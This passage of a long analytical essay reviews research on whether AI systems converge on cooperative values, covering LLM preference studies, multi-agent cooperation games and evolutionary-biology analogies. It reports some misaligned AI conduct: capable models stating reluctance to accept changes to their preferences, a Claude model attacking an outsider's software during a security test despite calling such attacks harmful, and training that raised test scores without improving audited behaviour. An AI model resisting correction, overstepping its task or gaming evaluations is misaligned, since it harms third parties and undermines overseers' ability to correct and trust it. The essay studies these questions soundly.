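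Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is how much the score varies between occasions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap between scores into a probability. If two outcomes' average scores differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, a model should choose the higher-scoring one about 84 per cent of the time.

Scores can predict a model's choices only if those choices are neither random nor circular, as when a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The scores predicted choices better for more capable models, and the largest models' preferences were circular less than 1 per cent of the time. When a question had no fixed options, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

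More capable models also had more similar scores. Some of this convergence is reassuring, since the more capable models more strongly disliked outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. But they were also less willing to accept changes to their own preferences, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument about protecting final goals. These findings come from the models' answers to questions, and no model in the study actually resisted a change.

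Part of the growing similarity could come from models becoming more consistent. If two models' true scores have a correlation of ρ, their measured scores have a correlation of about ρ√(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the variance in each model's measured scores that are not noise. If ρ is 0.8 for every pair, the measured correlation is 0.4 for two weak models with r = 0.5 and 0.76 for two strong models with r = 0.95. It nearly doubles even though the strong models' values are no closer than the weak models'. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) allows that its own results on moral dilemmas may only show larger models becoming more predictable, rather than approaching a common moral outlook.

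### How firm the preferences are

Two studies from June 2026 tested whether such preferences hold when the question changes. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from the earlier list and wrote six variants of each to make 100 "ladders", each with seven rungs from least to most desirable. A ladder might run from a drug that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They then had models choose between each rung and each of the same 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers the higher rungs should choose them over any one of those 30 outcomes at least as often as it chooses the lower rungs.

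Across 16 model configurations, the order held all the way up the ladder in 59.5 per cent of cases on average. When the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the higher one about 97 per cent of the time, so they understood the ladders. The test is strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure. If each of the six steps independently had a 92 per cent chance of going the right way, only about 61 per cent of ladders would pass. The typical model therefore followed the general order but got some steps wrong.

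Larger models did not reliably do better. Without time to reason, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models from OpenAI passed 25.3 per cent of the time, the middle one 54.1 per cent and the largest 41.3 per cent. When the models reasoned before answering, the figures rose to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent. This is some evidence that reasoning makes preferences more coherent, but the machine in the paperclip story would pass every time, because coherent preferences can still be bad ones.

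In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), five models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes changed little between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the list included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which would stay at opposite ends in almost any setting.

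Finer trade-offs changed much more across settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest, so a model that treated one outcome as worth two of another in one setting might treat it as worth nearly five in another. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions in which the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

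This makes the most alarming numbers in *Utility Engineering* hard to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They assumed that the value of saving N people has the form a ln N + b, with a and b fitted separately for each country. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (b₂ − b₁)/a, so small changes in the gap b₂ − b₁ have large effects. Halving the gap would reduce ten lives to about three. The preference might still be there, but this sensitivity is a reason not to treat ten as a fixed fact about the model.

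The scores may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models were told that success at a task would bring about an outcome they had ranked either high or low. The tasks included writing essays and translating from Chinese. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake found no reliable difference in the quality of the work. By contrast, a person who cared deeply about curing a disease would probably try harder if a cure depended on it.

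### Shared text or shared intelligence

Even if the similarity is real, it could have come from the text the models were trained on rather than from their intelligence. Two students who learned history from the same textbook will make many of the same judgements, and the better student will reproduce the book more faithfully. Language models from different companies are trained on much of the same human writing, and Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that this explains the convergence. Heylighen similarly holds that models pick up human values along with human knowledge.

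One of the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested fits this explanation, because it already had a rough sense of better and worse before any training as an assistant. This version of GLM-4.5 had only learned to predict text. It kept a whole ladder in order only 10.1 per cent of the time, but on 99 of the 100 ladders the height of the rung helped to predict its choices.

What the models agree on also suggests that their views come from human text. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about 150 American policy proposals, on subjects such as healthcare and immigration, and found that the models' views clustered together. An intelligence that had never read anything by humans would have no reason to share those views. It is much more likely that the models picked them up from similar documents and from companies with similar ideas about how an assistant should behave.

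A model's values appear to depend partly on who built it, which would be unlikely if intelligence alone determined them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) found that models from the same developer answered more alike. *Are We Aligned?* (2025), which compared 23 models, found strong correlations within families, though sometimes between families as well. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that successive releases in one family had different value profiles. Developers can also deliberately change a model's values. When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including on questions outside the training set.

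None of this rules out the possibility that intelligence itself also pushes AIs towards cooperation. To separate its effect from that of human text, researchers would need equally capable AIs trained on unrelated sources, but all large language models learn from much the same human writing. The evidence so far supports only the effect of human text. Learning from that text could still produce decent AIs, but it includes the thoughts of tyrants and swindlers as well as those of nurses, and a model has to learn how all of them think to predict them all well. Which of them the finished model resembles depends largely on its later training.

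### How AI agents treat each other

Early experiments on cooperation showed large differences between models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one agent could give some of its resources to another, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but each donor saw how generous the recipient had recently been. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived and passed their strategies on to six newcomers. The experiment ran for ten generations.

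Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three of five runs. Average donations started at 50 per cent or more in those three runs and at 44 and 47 per cent in the other two, so a small initial difference may have decided the outcome. Groups of GPT-4o agents became less generous in all five runs. Groups of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved in several runs before cooperation collapsed.

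Selection may not have caused these changes. The new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so generosity might have grown even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition to its own experiment to address the same problem.

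In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, against each other and classic strategies such as Tit for Tat. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier example of two AIs sharing electricity, where cooperating is worthwhile if the next round has at least half the weight of the present one. The researchers told the models the chance that a match would end after each round. When it was 10 per cent, the next round had a weight of 0.9, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in more than 85 per cent of moves.

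When each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last, the weight on future rounds fell to 0.25 and cheating scored better than cooperating. Gemini's cooperation rate dropped to 2.2 per cent, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 95.7 per cent. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase of the tournament. Gemini went from 2 of the 24 places to 16, and GPT-4o mini had none by the third phase.

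Gemini behaved as though cooperation were only a means to a higher score. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating even when this lowered its own score. An agent that valued cooperation for its own sake would do this, but so would one that cooperated out of fixed habit or had misjudged the game.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found a way to distinguish habit from concern for others. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining savings with probability p. If everyone contributes an equal share of the target, each player keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) units on average, so meeting the target is worthwhile for the group only when p is above one half.

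When p is zero, there is no disaster to prevent. Contributing then costs the player and helps nobody, so neither selfishness nor kindness can explain it. Yet four of the five models contributed about as much as they did when there was a risk. xAI's Grok 4.20 gave an average of 37.4 units, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 20.9, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 20.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gave 18.0. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing, though it gave its usual share at every risk above zero.

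Three of the models could mostly identify which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but this ability barely affected how they played. One sentence in the instructions had a much larger effect. When it stated that only the player's own final payment mattered, Haiku's contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4, though Grok still contributed 36.7.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models this kind of instruction, telling them to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In games played only once, the newer models almost always refused to cooperate, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The average result was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

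The researchers then added arrangements that make cooperation advantageous. Playing repeatedly with the same partner raised the average to 0.59. Letting agents hand their decision to a mediator, whose rules everyone could see, raised it to 0.70, and letting them agree on payments to each other raised it to 0.80. Information about a new partner's past conduct helped much less, with averages of 0.23 and 0.32 in two versions. Most of the reasons the models gave for cooperating concerned their own points.

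The table compares the three developers whose models appear in all four studies.

| Experiment | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations over ten generations (Vallinder and Hughes) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: grew in 3 of 5 runs | Gemini 1.5 Flash: some gains, then collapses | GPT-4o: fell in all 5 runs |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 10% chance of ending, rival models together (Payne and Alloui-Cros) | Claude 3 Haiku: cooperated in 95.8% of moves | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 92.5% | GPT-4o mini: 95.7% |
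| Prisoner's dilemma, 75% chance of ending (Payne and Alloui-Cros) | Not entered | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.2% | GPT-4o mini: 95.7% |
| Single games, told to maximise own points (Tewolde and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: almost always defected | Gemini 3 Flash: almost always defected | GPT-5.2: almost always defected |
| Shared pool with no risk (Huynh and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5: gave 20.9 of 40 units | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: 20.0 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 0.0 |

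No developer's models are the most cooperative in every game. OpenAI's were the least generous in the donation game and the most trusting in short prisoner's dilemmas. The models also differ in age and size, so the table can't be used to rank the companies. It does show that how a model plays one game is a poor guide to how another model from the same company will play a different game.

Two of the studies also simulated competition between models, and their results are relevant to the disagreement between Vallstrom and Hendrycks. Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned more. In the single games, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the more cooperative agents died out. With repeated play, mediators or payments, it rose to 0.99 or higher.

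Huynh and colleagues found that whether competition rewarded cooperation also depended on the number of competitors. Within a group, the player who contributes least ends up with the most, so selection in a population of six agents favoured Qwen, which often stopped contributing in the last round. When the risk of disaster was 90 per cent, groups selected this way met the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection favoured Gemini, which contributed equal shares, when the risk was moderate or high, because a model that ruins its own group also loses out when the group fails.

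The agents in these games played against other AIs or simple programs, so the results do not show how they would treat people who can offer them nothing.

### Whether good conduct carries over

An AI can also learn to behave well in training and then do something else in a new situation. In a classic demonstration from 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game and rewarded it for reaching a coin. The coin always lay at the far right of the level, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities but used them for a goal that nobody had intended.

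Language models can make a similar mistake about what people want. Suppose someone always picks the more honest of two letters, and the honest letter is always the more formal one. A model seeing these choices might conclude that the person values honesty, or that they like formal language. *Deep Value Benchmark* sets up cases like this and then separates the two features. Models tended to follow the superficial feature, such as formality. They did somewhat better with explicit guidance, so they had some ability to recognise the deeper value but did not use it by default.

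Better training can reduce misbehaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Giving advice is quite different from facing a temptation, so the model must have learned something more general than a rehearsed answer. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits.

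The last result shows that test scores can mislead, because a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the direct method worked. The other results suggest that teaching a model the reasons for good conduct helps. A model can probably use such reasons only because it has already learned from human writing what people mean by words like "honest" and "cruel". If so, training on human writing would help developers teach good conduct even if it did not produce good conduct by itself.

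Anthropic has not found this easy to do reliably. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was describing how often such efforts fall short, which is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training can carry over.

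Models may also do things that they can recognise as wrong. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a Claude model that attacked an outsider's software project during a security test. When researchers later asked the model about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful, but it still attacked when they replayed the test.

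This resembles Dung's superintelligence, which could answer every question about ethics correctly without any motive to act on the answers. The comparison is not exact, because an answer to a separate question doesn't show what the model considered while it acted. It may have judged the attack harmful and gone ahead, or it may never have considered the harm. In either case, its ability to recognise harm did not stop it. Cases like this are a problem for the view that better moral understanding improves conduct by itself.

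### More capable systems and other kinds of training

A far more capable AI would face choices that no model in these experiments faced. The models could win points in a game, but none could gain lasting power by betraying its partners. Good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of what a stronger system would do, as Bostrom's example of an AI that wants decimals of pi illustrates. Less cooperation from a more capable model is hardly more reliable as evidence that it is less kind, because a model that contributes to a pointless pool may be confused, and its successor might just have stopped wasting its money.

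Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would pass all the trials 5 per cent of the time. That rate might be tolerable in a chatbot that people can correct, but it would be much too high for an AI that made thousands of decisions and could escape control with one successful betrayal.

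The results are an even poorer guide to AIs that learn mainly by reinforcement. Whatever language models seem to have absorbed about better and worse came from human writing, and an AI that learned only from scores would have no such source. The agent in the coin game learned this way, and it ended up with the goal of reaching the right-hand side of the screen, which was simple and harmless but had nothing to do with cooperation.

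Many systems will fall between these extremes, starting with human text and then learning from a large number of rewards for completing tasks. It is uncertain how much of the original influence would survive. As with loyalty to a partner, that depends partly on whether graders notice and penalise bad conduct. In the games, changing one sentence could switch models between cooperating and defecting. This suggests that their cooperative habits are not yet very firm, so long training could push them far in either direction.

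## What the variety of organisms shows about convergence

Language models learn from much the same human writing, so their similar values may only reflect a shared source. Two species may likewise resemble each other only because both inherited a trait from a common ancestor. Biologists can often rule this out by reconstructing family trees. If life tends towards cooperation or kindness, those traits should have evolved many times in lineages whose ancestors lacked them.

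### Counting independent origins

A trait that thousands of species share may have evolved only once. More than 14,000 species of ants, bees and wasps live in colonies with queens and workers, but *Social parasitism and the molecular basis of phenotypic evolution* reports only a little over 11 separate origins. All living ants, for example, inherited colony life from the same ancestor. The 14,000 species therefore count as only about a dozen cases when used as evidence of how readily such colonies evolve.

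To count how many times a trait originated, biologists draw the family tree, mark which species have the trait, and look for the history that needs the fewest changes. Suppose A and B are sister species, as are C and D, and E is a more distant relative of all four. If only A and B live in colonies, a single change in their common ancestor explains it. If only A and C do, then either colony life evolved twice, or it evolved once in the ancestor of all four and later disappeared in both B and D. The first history needs two changes rather than three, so biologists would count two origins.

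This method can mislead when species often lose the trait, as some bees have lost social living. Rehan, Leys and Schwarz (2012), in *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees*, studied a large subfamily whose common ancestor already lived in very small societies. At least four of its lineages have gone back to nesting alone, while true worker castes evolved only twice.

The count also depends on which feature biologists compare. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, but they inherited the arm bones in them from the same four-limbed ancestor.

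Even an accurate count of how often a trait evolved is weak evidence of how likely it was to evolve, unless we also know how often it failed to. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that sabre teeth evolved at least five times among meat-eating mammals. Sabre teeth were nearly inevitable if only six lineages ever hunted in a way that made them useful, but unlikely if five hundred did. Biologists seldom know which number is closer to the true one, because a lineage that failed to evolve a trait leaves no sign that it ever needed it.

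### Whether a rerun of life would end the same way

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would reappear, even in a million reruns. Natural selection favours useful mutations, but chance determines which mutations occur and in what order. A useful mutation can also vanish because its first few carriers happen to die. Early accidents affect which later mutations are helpful, so two histories that begin almost identically can end very differently.

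The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris expects a rerun of evolution to end much as the original did, because he thinks there are only a few good solutions to the problems organisms face. He argues in *Evolution* (2010) that flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropods, the dinosaur group that includes the ancestors of birds. The University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET. So where is he?* reports his claim that creatures resembling humans should have evolved on other Earth-like planets.

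Conway Morris extends the argument to social life. The University of Edinburgh's *Life's Solution* (2024), a summary of one of his lectures, mentions a "literally colossal convergence" between the societies of sperm whales and elephants. In both, related females live together and protect each other's calves, while adult males spend much of their time elsewhere. The resemblance is impressive because the last common ancestor of whales and elephants was probably a small animal that lived nothing like this. But both inherited live birth, milk and a bond between mother and calf from earlier mammals, so their societies evolved separately from a starting point that already included care for the young.

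Gould's side can point to types of organism that have evolved only once. Blount and colleagues list elephants, octopuses, chameleons and hominins, the group that contains humans and their extinct relatives. They also cite New Zealand, which had no native land mammals except bats. Its birds and insects did not evolve into copies of the mammals found elsewhere. Instead, the islands had flightless parrots, giant eagles and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground.

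Two lineages can also solve the same problem in different ways. The woodpecker and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of wood. The woodpecker hammers with its beak and reaches in with a long tongue, while the aye-aye gnaws with its teeth and reaches in with a long finger. Their methods differ because birds and primates inherited different body parts to adapt.

Both sides can produce long lists of examples, so the lists do not settle how often evolution repeats itself. Blount and colleagues find one fairly consistent pattern: close relatives evolve similar solutions more often than distant ones. Close relatives start with similar genes and ways of building a body, so the same mutations tend to be available and useful to them. This is a reason for caution about expecting the same convergence in AI, which shares no genes with any animal. An AI trained on human writing does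 inherit something from people, but not the biology behind their social feelings.

### A rerun in twelve flasks

Gould thought nobody could perform his experiment, but the biologist Richard Lenski had begun a small version of it in 1988. He started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from identical ancestors, kept each in its own flask and fed them all the same sugar, glucose. Each day, someone moves 1 per cent of every population to a fresh flask. The bacteria double about 6.6 times to regain their numbers, or more than 2,000 times a year. The experiment had reached 82,000 generations when it returned to Lenski's university after three years in Texas, according to Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025).

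The 12 populations have evolved similarly in most respects. All of them evolved larger cells and faster growth. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that after 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70 per cent fitter than the ancestor, while two populations typically differed in fitness by only a few per cent. Mutations in different populations often affected the same genes, though rarely the same letter of DNA.

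The main exception involves citrate, a chemical that is in the flasks for reasons other than feeding the bacteria. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to do so, and multiplied until the liquid became visibly cloudier. None of the other 11 populations had done the same by 2018, when the experiment had passed 65,000 generations.

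The ability might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. Lenski's group could test which was true because they freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them. They restarted the population from 16 points in its history and let it evolve again thousands of times. Only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again, so something in the population's earlier history had made it more likely.

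Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why the bacteria took so long to evolve the ability to feed on citrate. The ability would have helped the original bacteria slightly, but mutations that improved their use of glucose helped much more, so bacteria with those mutations would have outcompeted any early citrate-eaters. The ability could spread only once that competition had weakened.

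Conway Morris accepts that chance played a part in this flask, but calls it "of only parochial relevance", since most other microbes can use citrate anyway. A trait that almost never evolves when easier improvements are available may evolve quickly when the organism has no alternative. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* describes an experiment in which citrate was the bacteria's only source of carbon, and citrate-eaters appeared within 12 to 100 generations.

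Conway Morris asks whether the ability will evolve somewhere among bacteria. The owner of a single flask would want to know whether it will evolve in that flask, and in 11 of the 12 flasks it did not. People who hope that AI will become kind are in that owner's position. Even if most intelligent species in the galaxy were kind, that would do little for humanity if the first superintelligence on Earth was not.

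### When it pays to help relatives

Biologists call rb > c, the condition under which a gene for helping relatives tends to spread, Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton, who published it in 1964. It explains much of the cooperation that has evolved repeatedly. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, gives a version for an animal that can either leave home to breed or stay and help its mother. Selection favours staying when

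b × r(sib) > c × r(off)

Here b is the number of extra siblings the helper makes possible, c is the number of offspring it gives up, and the two r terms are its relatedness to siblings and to offspring.

Suppose a young wasp could raise 4 offspring by leaving the nest, or help her mother raise 5 extra young by staying. She is related to her own offspring by 1/2, so leaving is worth 4 × 1/2 = 2. If her mother mated with only one male, she is also related to her siblings by 1/2 on average, so staying is worth 2.5 and selection favours it. But if her mother mated equally with two males, the average falls to 3/8, staying is worth only about 1.9, and selection favours leaving.

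Insect colonies fit this reasoning. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, report that colonies with fully committed sterile workers evolved only where a single female founded the nest after mating with one male for life. Such colonies evolved separately in several groups of bees and wasps, in ants, and in termites, which *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?* calls "basically social cockroaches". Permanently sterile workers seem not to exist outside the insects. Naked mole-rats come close, but their workers can still become breeders.

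Shared ancestry complicates even this evidence. One study traced eight origins of colony life among ants, bees and wasps to ancestors whose females mated once. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* points out that this would be unsurprising if most ancestral species in the group mated once anyway. The probability that all eight origins would fit the pattern by chance is 43 per cent if 90 per cent of ancestral species mated once, but only 0.4 per cent if half did. The count therefore supports Hamilton's rule less strongly than it first appears to, though the logic of the rule does not depend on it.

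### How bodies and colonies deal with cheats

Multicellular life has also evolved at least 25 times, by Howe and colleagues' count, though most of these origins produced loose groups whose cells can still live alone. Complex bodies have evolved at least seven times, according to *Cancer across the tree of life*: once in animals, twice in fungi, once in land plants, and at least three times among algae.

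Most of the cells in an animal's body leave no descendants in the next generation. Selection can favour this sacrifice because the body usually grows from a single cell, such as a fertilised egg, so its cells are all clones with a relatedness of 1. A gene that makes skin cells give up reproduction then spreads if it produces any net gain for the whole body.

Starting from one cell also helps natural selection remove cheats, which are mutant cells that multiply in ways that harm the body. They may outnumber their neighbours, but an offspring that grows from one of them will consist entirely of cheats and will probably do badly. As a further defence, many animals set aside early in life the cells that will become eggs or sperm. The worm *C. elegans* does this after four rounds of cell division, so a mutation that later arises in its gut or skin cannot reach the next generation.

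Slime moulds show what can happen without these defences. Separate cells crawl together to form a stalk and a cluster of spores, and the cells in the stalk die to lift the spores higher. In one wild species, the cells that gather have an average relatedness of 0.98. Even so, some strains cheat by contributing more than their share to the spores. Howe and colleagues think such conflict helps explain why slime moulds never evolved permanent bodies.

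Howe and colleagues also warn against taking humans as typical. Many starfish, flatworms and other animals can reproduce by splitting or budding, which lets mutant cells pass to the next generation in groups, yet cheating still seems rare. But when colonies of one sea squirt fuse, cells from one partner sometimes take over the other's reproductive organs without helping to build its body. Cancer cells usually die with the animal, but some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams have evolved to spread from one animal to another.

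Honeybees maintain cooperation partly by force. The queen mates with many males, so the workers have different fathers and conflicting interests. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, a worker is related by 0.25 to the queen's sons but by only 0.15, on average, to the sons of other workers. Selection therefore favours workers that destroy each other's eggs, which honeybees do. This keeps the colony orderly without requiring any bee to care about the others.

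### The major transitions

Biologists call the formation of bodies and colonies major transitions in evolution. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made the idea famous, and *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* summarises their list. It includes separate molecules joining into chromosomes, simple cells into complex ones, cells into animals, plants and fungi, and individuals into colonies. After a transition, units that used to reproduce alone can do so only as parts of a larger whole. The list ends with human societies, which fit this definition poorly because their members still have children of their own. Stewart's prediction of a cooperative cosmos extends the same sequence.

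Bourke, following the biologist David Queller, divides the transitions into fraternal ones, which unite relatives, and egalitarian ones, which unite non-relatives. Bodies and insect colonies arose through fraternal transitions. Biologists disagree about how much conflict these transitions had to overcome. Jacobus Boomsma argues that there was very little at the start, because a helper whose parents pair for life is as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring. Bourke thinks this overlooks a difference between clones and families. The cells in a body are clones, so they have no conflict over which of them reproduces. But if a termite replaces her mother as queen, she gains offspring related to her by 1/2, while her sisters have to raise nieces and nephews related to them by only 1/4.

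An alliance between humans and AI would be egalitarian, because the partners would be unrelated. The best-known precedent is the complex cell, which began when one cell engulfed another. The engulfed cell's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the larger cell with energy. Mitochondria and their hosts can now reproduce only together, so neither gains by destroying the other. An AI that could build its own computers would not depend on people in this way. The precedent is also mixed for the weaker partner, since mitochondria have survived for more than a billion years but have lost most of their genes.

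### Parasites, killers and loners

Evolution has also repeatedly produced traits that nobody would want in an AI. Some bees, wasps and ants are social parasites, which enter the nests of other species and get the workers there to raise their young. *Social parasitism and the molecular basis of phenotypic evolution* counts at least 12 origins of this habit in bees and three in wasps, besides several in ants. Exploiting colonies has therefore evolved at least as often in these insects as forming them. This shows that successful cooperation creates an opportunity for agents that don't cooperate. It doesn't make exploitation the more natural outcome, since parasites need hosts and most species in these groups are not parasites.

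In birds, the habit of always leaving one's eggs for other species to raise has evolved about seven times. A newly hatched common cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. Honeyguides belong to a different family and evolved the habit separately, and their chicks kill the host's young with sharp hooks on their beaks. The killing has evolved repeatedly because the chicks face the same problem of having to share their food if the host's young survive. The foster parents cannot retaliate, and the chick will not need their help once it has grown.

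Infanticide is also common among mammals other than lions. Biologists have recorded males killing infants in more than 100 species, including langur monkeys and many rodents. These animals are often highly social. Living in a group lets a male take over several females at once, so he has more to gain from killing their infants.

Octopuses are the best test of whether intelligence by itself leads to social life. They can solve puzzles and open jars, and have around 500 million neurons, more than a pigeon. Their last common ancestor with humans lived over 500 million years ago and probably resembled a simple worm, so their intelligence evolved separately. Yet most octopuses live alone, and many eat smaller octopuses. A mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so her young grow up without care.

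Apes, elephants, dolphins, crows and parrots are all intelligent, and most of them are social, so an optimist could reply that octopuses are unusual. But social life may have made these animals intelligent, since a social animal has to keep track of its allies and rivals. If so, intelligence from another source, such as training on mathematics and programming, need not come with social feeling.

Chimpanzees and bonobos are very similar animals of about equal intelligence, but they treat strangers very differently. They separated only one to two million years ago, and are equally close relatives of humans. Male chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territory and sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. Bonobo groups often mingle and share food when they meet, and researchers have seen almost no killing among them. Male bonobos still fight one another frequently, so bonobos are not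 gentler in every way. One hypothesis is that bonobos had more plentiful food, which let females stay together and form alliances against aggressive males.

Ant workers feed their nestmates and die defending the nest, but attack ants of the same species from other colonies. One colony of Argentine ants extends for about 6,000 kilometres along the coasts of southern Europe. Ants from opposite ends of this colony accept each other, but they fight ants from a rival colony in Spain. A society of AIs could likewise be peaceful among its members while being deadly to everyone else.

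### Whether niceness is unnatural

In 2022 Soares argued that niceness is unnatural, meaning that we should not expect minds in general to have it. He thinks people are kind because kindness helped their ancestors have more children, presumably by making it easier to form alliances. But an agent could get allies without caring what happens to anyone. It could build a reputation for honesty, make its thoughts easy for others to check, or merge with a potential ally.

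Agents that adopt some of each other's goals could still differ in how much weight they give to others, how long they stay patient, and which kinds of cheating they punish. Soares expects that if an alien mind settled these details differently from humans, people would not recognise the result as niceness.

He also suspects that empathy depends on a peculiarity of human brains. People may understand others partly with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain is a little painful. This shortcut works because human brains are much alike. An AI with a very different mind might learn to predict pain accurately without feeling anything like it. Soares compares expecting AIs to be nice to knowing only horses and expecting every powerful vehicle to be edible.

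Finally, an AI might acquire some niceness and later get rid of it. If it cared about people it could see but not about people far away, it might notice the inconsistency and resolve it by caring about neither group, whereas a human might resolve it by caring about both.

One commenter replied that "niceness is contingent" would be a better description, because nice behaviour occurs often and reliably in nature. Some evidence supports this. Vampire bats share blood with hungry companions, some of them unrelated, and birds and mammals in many separate lineages help raise young that are not their own. Soares's argument implies that kindness depends on particular conditions, but those conditions may be common. For example, citrate-eating was contingent in Lenski's flasks but is widespread among bacteria.

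However, the birds and mammals in these examples care for their young, live among others of similar strength, and often meet the same individuals again. The recurrence of kindness among them shows that it suits these shared conditions, but is weaker evidence about minds that developed under different ones. Another commenter thought niceness might be a natural concept that many minds would share, but agreed with Soares that it could be specific to an environment made up mostly of human minds.

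Other replies concerned what developers could do. One commenter accepted that rerunning the selection that made people kind would be hopeless, since nearly all of its many possible outcomes would be ruinous. But he thought developers might not need to rerun it. If they understood how kindness works in a human brain, they could try to build something similar, whatever accidents had first produced it. He also thought that an AI that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would try to keep that value while resolving its other inner conflicts. Both suggestions are about making AIs kind on purpose, and don't give a reason to expect kindness from an AI whose developers failed.

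### Which problems an AI would share with social animals

Bodies and tactics converge when different lineages face the same problem and have similar materials for solving it. Sharks and dolphins are both streamlined because water resists fast-swimming fish and mammals in the same way. To predict whether AIs would converge on kindness, we therefore have to ask which of the problems that kindness solved would also be problems for them.

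Helping relatives is the most widespread kind of cooperation, and an AI's nearest equivalent to relatives is its own copies. If every copy wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, the copies have even less reason to fight than the cells of a body do. If each copy instead wants a high number in its own reward counter, they could be rivals despite being identical. Either way, their relationship gives them no reason to care about humans.

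An AI also has no long childhood. Human babies are helpless for years, and people who were moved by a baby's cries left more surviving children. This tenderness now extends to other people's babies and even to puppies. An AI could copy itself in its adult form, so it would never have to raise anyone. It does depend on people during training, but as a child rather than a parent. Training favours AIs that are good at getting approval, much as selection favours children who are good at getting care.

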